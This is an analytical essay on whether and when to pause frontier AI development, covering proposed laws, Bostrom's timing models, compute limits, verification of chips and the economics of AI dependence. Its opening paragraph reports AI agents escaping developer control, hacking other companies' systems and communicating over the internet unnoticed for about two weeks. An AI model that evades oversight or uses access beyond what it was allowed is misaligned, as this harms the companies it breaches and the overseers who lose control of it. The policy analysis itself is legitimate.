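The sponsors of the American bill could cite incidents that had shocked the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress,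 according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

President Trump chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the year to form safety teams and hire outside auditors.

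Some of these companies had already promised to stop in certain circumstances. In 2023 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. As with the embryo-editing companies' promises, the company that would lose money from a halt decides whether one is needed.

### Reasons to start now

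Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop a dangerous ability, so a developer who waits for clear signs of danger may train a dangerous system before recognising it. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop well before it is likely to become dangerous. They point out that stopping also becomes harder once a dangerous system exists. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running a copy takes far fewer. Governments that acted too late would have to control how people use chips everywhere, as well as who trains new models.

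Starting early is also risky, even for people who want a pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Unheeded warnings can have a similar effect if no catastrophe follows.

This objection applies most to a short, fixed pause like the one the 2023 letter proposed. A six-month halt would have ended that autumn, after researchers had studied models of GPT-4's generation. They could not have watched a thousand agents coordinate an escape, because those models were not capable of it. The chance of learning about this kind of harm, q in the earlier worked example, would therefore have been low. The objection has less force against MIRI's treaty, which has no fixed end date and would keep developers from building the more dangerous systems in the meantime.

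Supporters of an early start also expect enforcement to become harder, as Miotti argues it will when equipment shrinks. Scher and colleagues add that governments probably have no large secret AI facilities yet but may build them as they recognise what is at stake.

But some enforcement tools could improve with time. Engineers have not yet built reliable, tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing, so inspectors would at first need regular physical access to data centres. A government that would refuse foreign inspectors today might accept such devices in five years. Whether delay helps or hurts enforcement depends partly on which changes faster, monitoring technology or the number of chips developers need.

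### Reasons to start later

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful once developers have AGI, meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work, but before they release it widely. Until then, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom assumes very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

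Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI would be a dependable assistant. It might be uncontrollable or unable to solve the safety problems of more capable systems, and building something more capable to solve them would increase the danger. They accept that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

A late pause would also be hard to carry out. The company that reached AGI first would be under the greatest pressure to continue, because its rivals would be close behind. If its lead were six months and the best pause lasted eighteen, the rivals would also have to stop for at least a year. They would need an agreement and a way to verify it, and negotiators could not set up inspections of the world's data centres in a few weeks. Anyone who prefers a late pause therefore has good reason to support early preparation,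 such as registering chips and training inspectors. One version of MIRI's treaty is phased in, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

Another argument for waiting is that if chipmakers and researchers keep working during a pause, developers could suddenly use several years of stored-up improvements when it ends. Suppose that each year the supply of computing power doubles and algorithms become six times as efficient. After a three-year pause, developers could train with the equivalent of 1,728 times as much computing power as before (8 × 216). If the pause also stopped research on algorithms, the increase would be only eightfold.

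So the size of the jump depends heavily on what the pause covers. Governments could raise the limit gradually, and at a tenfold increase each year, releasing the larger backlog would take a little over three years. But they would have to keep control while companies with idle chips pressed them to go faster. Bostrom also warns of the opposite failure, in which a short pause becomes a permanent ban.

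### Rivals who keep going

Opponents of any pause argue that stopping would let a rival take the lead. Scher and colleagues largely agree about a pause by only one country. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China alone might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

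Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supported an attempt to slow development on similar terms.

Their position makes sense if the danger falls on everyone, whoever builds the system. In the earlier example of two hostile armies, each did better with autonomous weapons whatever the other did. But suppose winning the AI race is worth 3 to a country, a disaster is worth −100, and the winner's system has a probability d of causing one. If its rival has stopped, a country that keeps going has an expected payoff of 3(1 − d) − 100d, which is negative once d is above about 3%. A country that believes the danger is greater than that should want to stop too, even if it could cheat without being caught. But if the rival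 keeps going, stopping alone may not prevent the disaster.

Governments' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter as much as their rivalry. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which implies that he thinks d is low. A president who thought d was 10% would have a selfish reason to seek an agreement with China.

### Bostrom's case about lost benefits

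The other objection to a pause is that people would die while waiting for cures. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

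The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, although most supporters of a pause want to build it later or at least leave the possibility open.

Bostrom's later models allow for delay, and a simplified version shows how they work. With 40 years left on average, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. Suppose safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year:

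| Risk if launched now | Chance of benefiting from a launch now | Chance of benefiting after a year's wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.975 × 55% = 53.6% | Wait |
| 20% | 80% | 0.975 × 82% = 80% | About equal |
| 5% | 95% | 0.975 × 95.5% = 93.1% | Launch |

If the risk of human extinction starts at 50%, the best delay is almost nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 20%. In this calculation, waiting any longer would lose more life than it saved, even though most people would find a 20% risk of extinction appalling.

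The calculation counts only people who are already alive, which Bostrom calls a person-affecting view. If future generations also count, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction far outweighs the loss of the 2.5% who die during a year's wait. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be justified on that basis. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

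Other assumptions also affect how long to wait. Valuing distant years less usually favours a longer wait, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence favours a shorter one. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. Old and sick people would gain more from an early launch than young and healthy ones. Yet the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom and Amodei, that arguing for faster AI development in present circumstances is "abhorrent".

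Bostrom does not treat his models as policy advice, because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He finds that a flexible policy works better than a fixed delay if decision-makers respond to safety tests. But the tests in his model are weak. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass any single test 80% of the time.

### What happens to a fixed compute limit

Several proposals identify dangerous systems by the number of operations used to train them, because regulators can measure that number before anyone knows what a model can do. A 2025 US Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. But a fixed limit allows more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer operations.

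Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of three times a year. At the faster rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4.6 × 10²³ after three.

The number of chips falls just as quickly. Suppose that an H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that a training run lasts 90 days:

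| Years from now | Operations needed, with sixfold gains | Chips needed, with sixfold gains | Chips needed, with threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 25,700 | 25,700 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 8,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 710 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 120 | 950 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 20 | 320 |

A satellite can spot a building that holds 25,700 H100 chips and the power supply to run them, but 20 of the chips would fit in a cupboard. MIRI's treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in a little over four years an unmonitored cluster of 16 could reproduce the result of today's 10²⁶-operation run within 90 days. If it improves threefold a year, clusters of that size would reach this point in almost seven years.

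MIRI's lower limit would also weaken if research continued. With sixfold gains a year, developers could get the results of today's 10²⁶ operations from 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. To hold capabilities steady, regulators would have to cut the limit to about 4.6 × 10²¹ within three years, less than half the level at which the treaty now begins monitoring. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research, although they think such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

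These projections may be too steep. The average trend across past models may not continue, and a technique that saves a lot of computing power in a huge training run may save less in a small one. A pause on large runs might also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need computing power for experiments.

Even so, the 10²⁶ line already looks too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The definition in S. 2938 would miss most of a leading company's new models. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, and a deadlock would leave the old one in place. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ could still catch these models,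 because a model can use fewer than 10²⁶ operations and exceed 10²⁴ many times over.

### What verification would need

Inspectors would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would suspect each other of hiding chips. Even a small hidden share could be dangerous. If a country had a million H100s and concealed 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under eight months.

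New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they would have to determine whether each large cluster is running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless AI work is difficult to tell from dangerous work. Outsiders' estimates would be a poor substitute for access, since Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

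Verifying a halt on research would be more intrusive. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors could also require permitted training runs to use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had continued the forbidden research. But research would still be harder to detect than 25,700 chips, which need a building, because people can share ideas in conversation.

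For now, a limit on frontier training looks easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, which an army might evade with a software update. The chance of discovering a secret programme (p in the example about armies) is higher when the programme needs a large data centre, though this advantage shrinks as algorithms improve.

American export controls already provide some of what a pause would need. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such licences could help governments learn who uses the chips abroad. The controls could also increase the time an American pause would gain. Unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or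 more, if it loses all access to these overseas data centres.

However, export controls keep chips from a rival, while MIRI's treaty needs that rival to open its data centres to inspectors. Controls give China a reason to develop its own chip industry, beyond the reach of American licences. They also encourage smuggling, which creates a stock of hidden chips that inspectors would struggle to find. China might also see a treaty as another attempt to hold it back. MIRI's plan would use export controls mainly against countries outside the agreement, with China helping to enforce them.

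### Signs that the window is closing

The clearest warning would be a frontier-level model trained on only a few hundred chips, especially by a company that regulators were not watching. The number of chips matters more than the number of operations because inspectors have to find physical equipment. Other warnings would be new factories for advanced chips outside today's few suppliers and the discovery of a large secret data centre.

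A change in how AI improves could make it too late to start a pause, even if training still required enormous data centres. Scher and colleagues point to OpenAI's o-series models, which give better answers by using more computing power on each question. A limit on training would not stop these gains. Automated AI research would cause a similar problem, because governments could no longer monitor progress by interviewing a few thousand people. They would have to inspect the use of existing models, which MIRI's treaty mostly leaves alone.

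Other developments would suggest that the window was staying open. Yearly efficiency gains could slow, or engineers could build monitoring devices that withstand determined tampering. The United States and China could also let each other's inspectors into a few data centres as a trial. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

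Governments that want to keep a later pause possible could start by registering large clusters of chips. A lower size threshold would keep the register useful for longer. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and training runs last 90 days, a register of clusters with 1,000 or more H100s would cover a repeat of today's 10²⁶-operation run for a little under two years. Lowering the threshold to 16 H100s would extend that to about four years, but the register would then have to include many universities and small companies.

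## How far institutions already depend on AI

Even if inspectors could find every large cluster of chips, legislators would still have to vote for a pause, and dependence on AI may make them less willing to. Institutions can depend on AI in two ways. A hospital that uses a model to write up patients' notes depends on a system that already exists. A lender to an AI company may depend on the company building more capable systems, because only those systems would earn enough to repay the loan. A pause would directly affect only the second kind of dependence, since the hospital could keep its model even under MIRI's strict draft treaty.

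The same companies sell existing AI models and build new ones, so customers' payments help fund training. A customer who has planned around next year's model has a reason to oppose a pause in development. But customers could also gain from a pause, because it could free computing power to serve them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) explains that data centres run research experiments, train new models and operate finished ones for customers. If research and training took up 40% of a company's chips and a pause freed those chips, the company would have two-thirds more computing power for its customers, and its prices would probably fall.

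### Use by firms and government agencies

Estimates of how many firms use AI run from a quarter to almost nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) attributes much of the spread to differences in whom each one covers and what it counts as use. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses. Ramp, which handles corporate spending, looks at its own customers' payments. The consultancy McKinsey surveys people in 97 countries, more than a third of whom work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

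| Survey | What counts as use | Share of firms or respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | Any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Executives in four countries, published February 2026 | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

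AI use is growing quickly on the Census Bureau's measure, which stood at 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the measure averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees over the six surveys to early October.

Most of this use is still light. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in a Census Bureau survey last winter, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment. A firm that has kept the same staff doing much the same work could probably go back to working without AI. However,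 these surveys are several months old, and averages obscure the firms that have reorganised around AI.

Employers may also depend on AI they never bought. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, but about 41% of individuals surveyed said they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap exists because large firms employ more people. But some workers also use tools their employers have not counted, so a manager who wanted to withdraw AI would first have to find out who was using it.

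American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. That total overstates their dependence, because nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not begun, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A better measure is the 445 uses that agencies classed as "high-impact", meaning AI output is the main basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. Some of these would be hard to replace quickly. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed uses whose origin agencies disclosed, so an agency may lack staff who could rebuild the service without AI.

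These figures measure how many institutions might side with AI companies if the companies said that a pause threatened the tools those institutions use. They don't measure the harm a pause would do, since firms and agencies could keep everything they now use.

### The Pentagon changes supplier

The American military has tested how hard it is to remove an AI model that many of its systems use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that it allow use for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and began removing its model, Claude. A federal appeals court let the exclusion stand in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

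The Pentagon took about eight months to remove Claude. It missed a deadline at the end of August because Claude was built into several systems, according to iNews24, a Korean site summarising a BBC report. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters. He said users of the Maven targeting system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An executive at Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to play down any disruption. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to an Anthropic model in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access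 amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

The Pentagon changed supplier but kept the technology, as did the cities that replaced Flock's cameras with Axon's. Its experience is good evidence that institutions can replace even a deeply embedded model when rivals sell similar ones, but it provides little evidence about whether they could give up AI altogether, since they could not then switch to a rival's product.

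Michael also explained why an existing user might want development to continue. He said relying on one model had been a mistake, because it might not have "kept up with the frontier". A pause that stopped every company would remove this worry, but the Pentagon would still worry about China. Military contracts give AI companies only a modest reason to resist a pause. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about a thousandth of what the United States now invests in data centres and their equipment each year.

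### Investment and share prices

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts that investment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. The economy can seem unable to do without it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers and related equipment rose 37.4%. The headline of Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* warns that the country could "be in a recession" without data centres.

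Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, reached a much smaller figure using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. In the simulation, the construction boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%.

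In Furman's simulation, if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. By then the economy would be roughly $250 billion a year smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is a serious cost, but Furman says it is "nothing resembling a recession". EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the consultancy also expects a retreat from AI investment to slow growth without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services holds up. A pause could meet that condition, since people could go on buying the services. The firm expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more because they supply the equipment. Supporters of a pause would need Taiwan's help to track new chips, so its losses also matter for enforcement.

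A pause could do more damage than a gradual slowdown, because investors would learn all at once that the models they were counting on would not arrive. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) notes that a change in expected policy could itself lower share prices, and cites an estimate that households spend 2.7 cents less for every dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share wealth would cut spending by $81 billion, or about 0.25% of GDP, and a $20 trillion fall would cut it by $540 billion, or 1.6%, which could well cause a recession.

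Nobody knows how much of companies' share value depends on future AI models. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. But some of them also earn a great deal from advertising, cloud storage and phones. Anthropic has a much more direct stake in frontier development. Investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Any pension fund that buys its shares has a small financial interest in opposing a pause in that development.

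Such interests can also shrink without any new law. By 16 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index had fallen more than 10% from its October record, according to 观察者网's *美联储主席警告：美国AI热潮若落空，美股恐大跌、失业率攀升* (2026). A pause proposed after a crash would put less share value at risk.

Debt may be a bigger obstacle to a ban than shareholders' losses. Borrowing linked to AI will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could need investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing share of it borrowed. Shareholders expect to lose money sometimes, but if a ban caused large losses at banks or insurers, the government might have to rescue them.

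### Political spending

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

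These sums show that parts of the industry will pay to influence AI law, but no pause has come close to passing, so we can't tell from them how hard the industry would fight one. At $840 billion a year, data centre investment reaches $125 million in under an hour and a half. If a pause became likely, companies could afford to spend many times what they have spent so far.

### Adoption without acceptance

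Most Americans remain uneasy about AI. Its spread has not brought the acceptance that Hartzog and Selinger feared would follow the spread of facial recognition. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

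People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast, and someone who believes it can still oppose a pause that lowers the value of their pension. The polls are good evidence that adoption has not yet made people comfortable with the pace of development, but weaker evidence that they would vote for a halt.

Voters made binding choices about data centres on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, most of which would restrict construction, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

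Opponents mostly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so a voter could reject a local data centre and still want better AI. Places that hold such votes are also likely to have strong opposition already. A company turned away by one town can build in another, or abroad, where American inspectors might find it harder to monitor the chips. The results show that local governments can refuse the industry, but they are weak evidence about support for a national pause.

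The country's two largest school districts have gone further and restricted the use of existing AI. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The Los Angeles moratorium is now a test of Acemoglu and Lensman's suggestion that secondary schools might be unable to give up language models.

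It is too early to say whether students obey the rules. Neither district appears to have published compliance figures, and the announcements show only that the districts adopted the rules. Schools can block websites on their own devices and networks and tell teachers not to assign AI work, but they have little control over students' phones at home or over AI features that software companies add to programs schools already use.

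New York City's previous ban on ChatGPT, which covered school devices and networks, lasted only from January to May 2023. The city dropped it well before most schools had built lessons around ChatGPT. The new rule has been in place for about three months. The districts could measure compliance by comparing network records with anonymous student surveys, which would also pick up use at home.

### Which way the window is moving

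Growing debt and wider ownership of AI shares are the clearest signs that a pause is becoming harder to impose, because both give more institutions a stake in the next generation of models. But most firms use AI only lightly, the Pentagon has changed supplier, and voters are hostile to AI, which suggests that a pause is still possible. Rising adoption could make a pause harder by creating more opponents, or easier by helping AI companies earn enough from existing models to survive one.

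Some of the data that would decide between these readings already exists inside AI companies, banks and government agencies.

| Measurement | Window closing | Window still open |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending after a new model appears | Nearly all of it moves to the new model within weeks | Many customers keep paying for older models |
| What happens when an AI service fails for a day | Hospitals and agencies cannot do essential work | Staff use another model or work without one |
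| Source of the money for AI companies' debts | Repayment depends on models not yet built | Revenue from existing models covers it |
| Polls that mention the costs of a pause | Support collapses | A majority still wants one |

Service failures would be especially informative because they remove AI without a law. A one-day failure would show how much an institution depends on existing systems, but not how it would adapt over a year without them. Customers' spending on older models comes closer to measuring how much they would lose from a pause on new ones. If a two-year-old model meets a bank's needs, the bank would lose little from a two-year pause.

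The Census Bureau's survey remains the best public record of how widely firms use AI, but changes in its wording make the results harder to compare over time. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so later results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked firms about "Super Intelligence", because an executive order directed federal agencies to use that name for AI. A sudden change in the next results could therefore reflect the new wording as well as any change in firms' use of AI.
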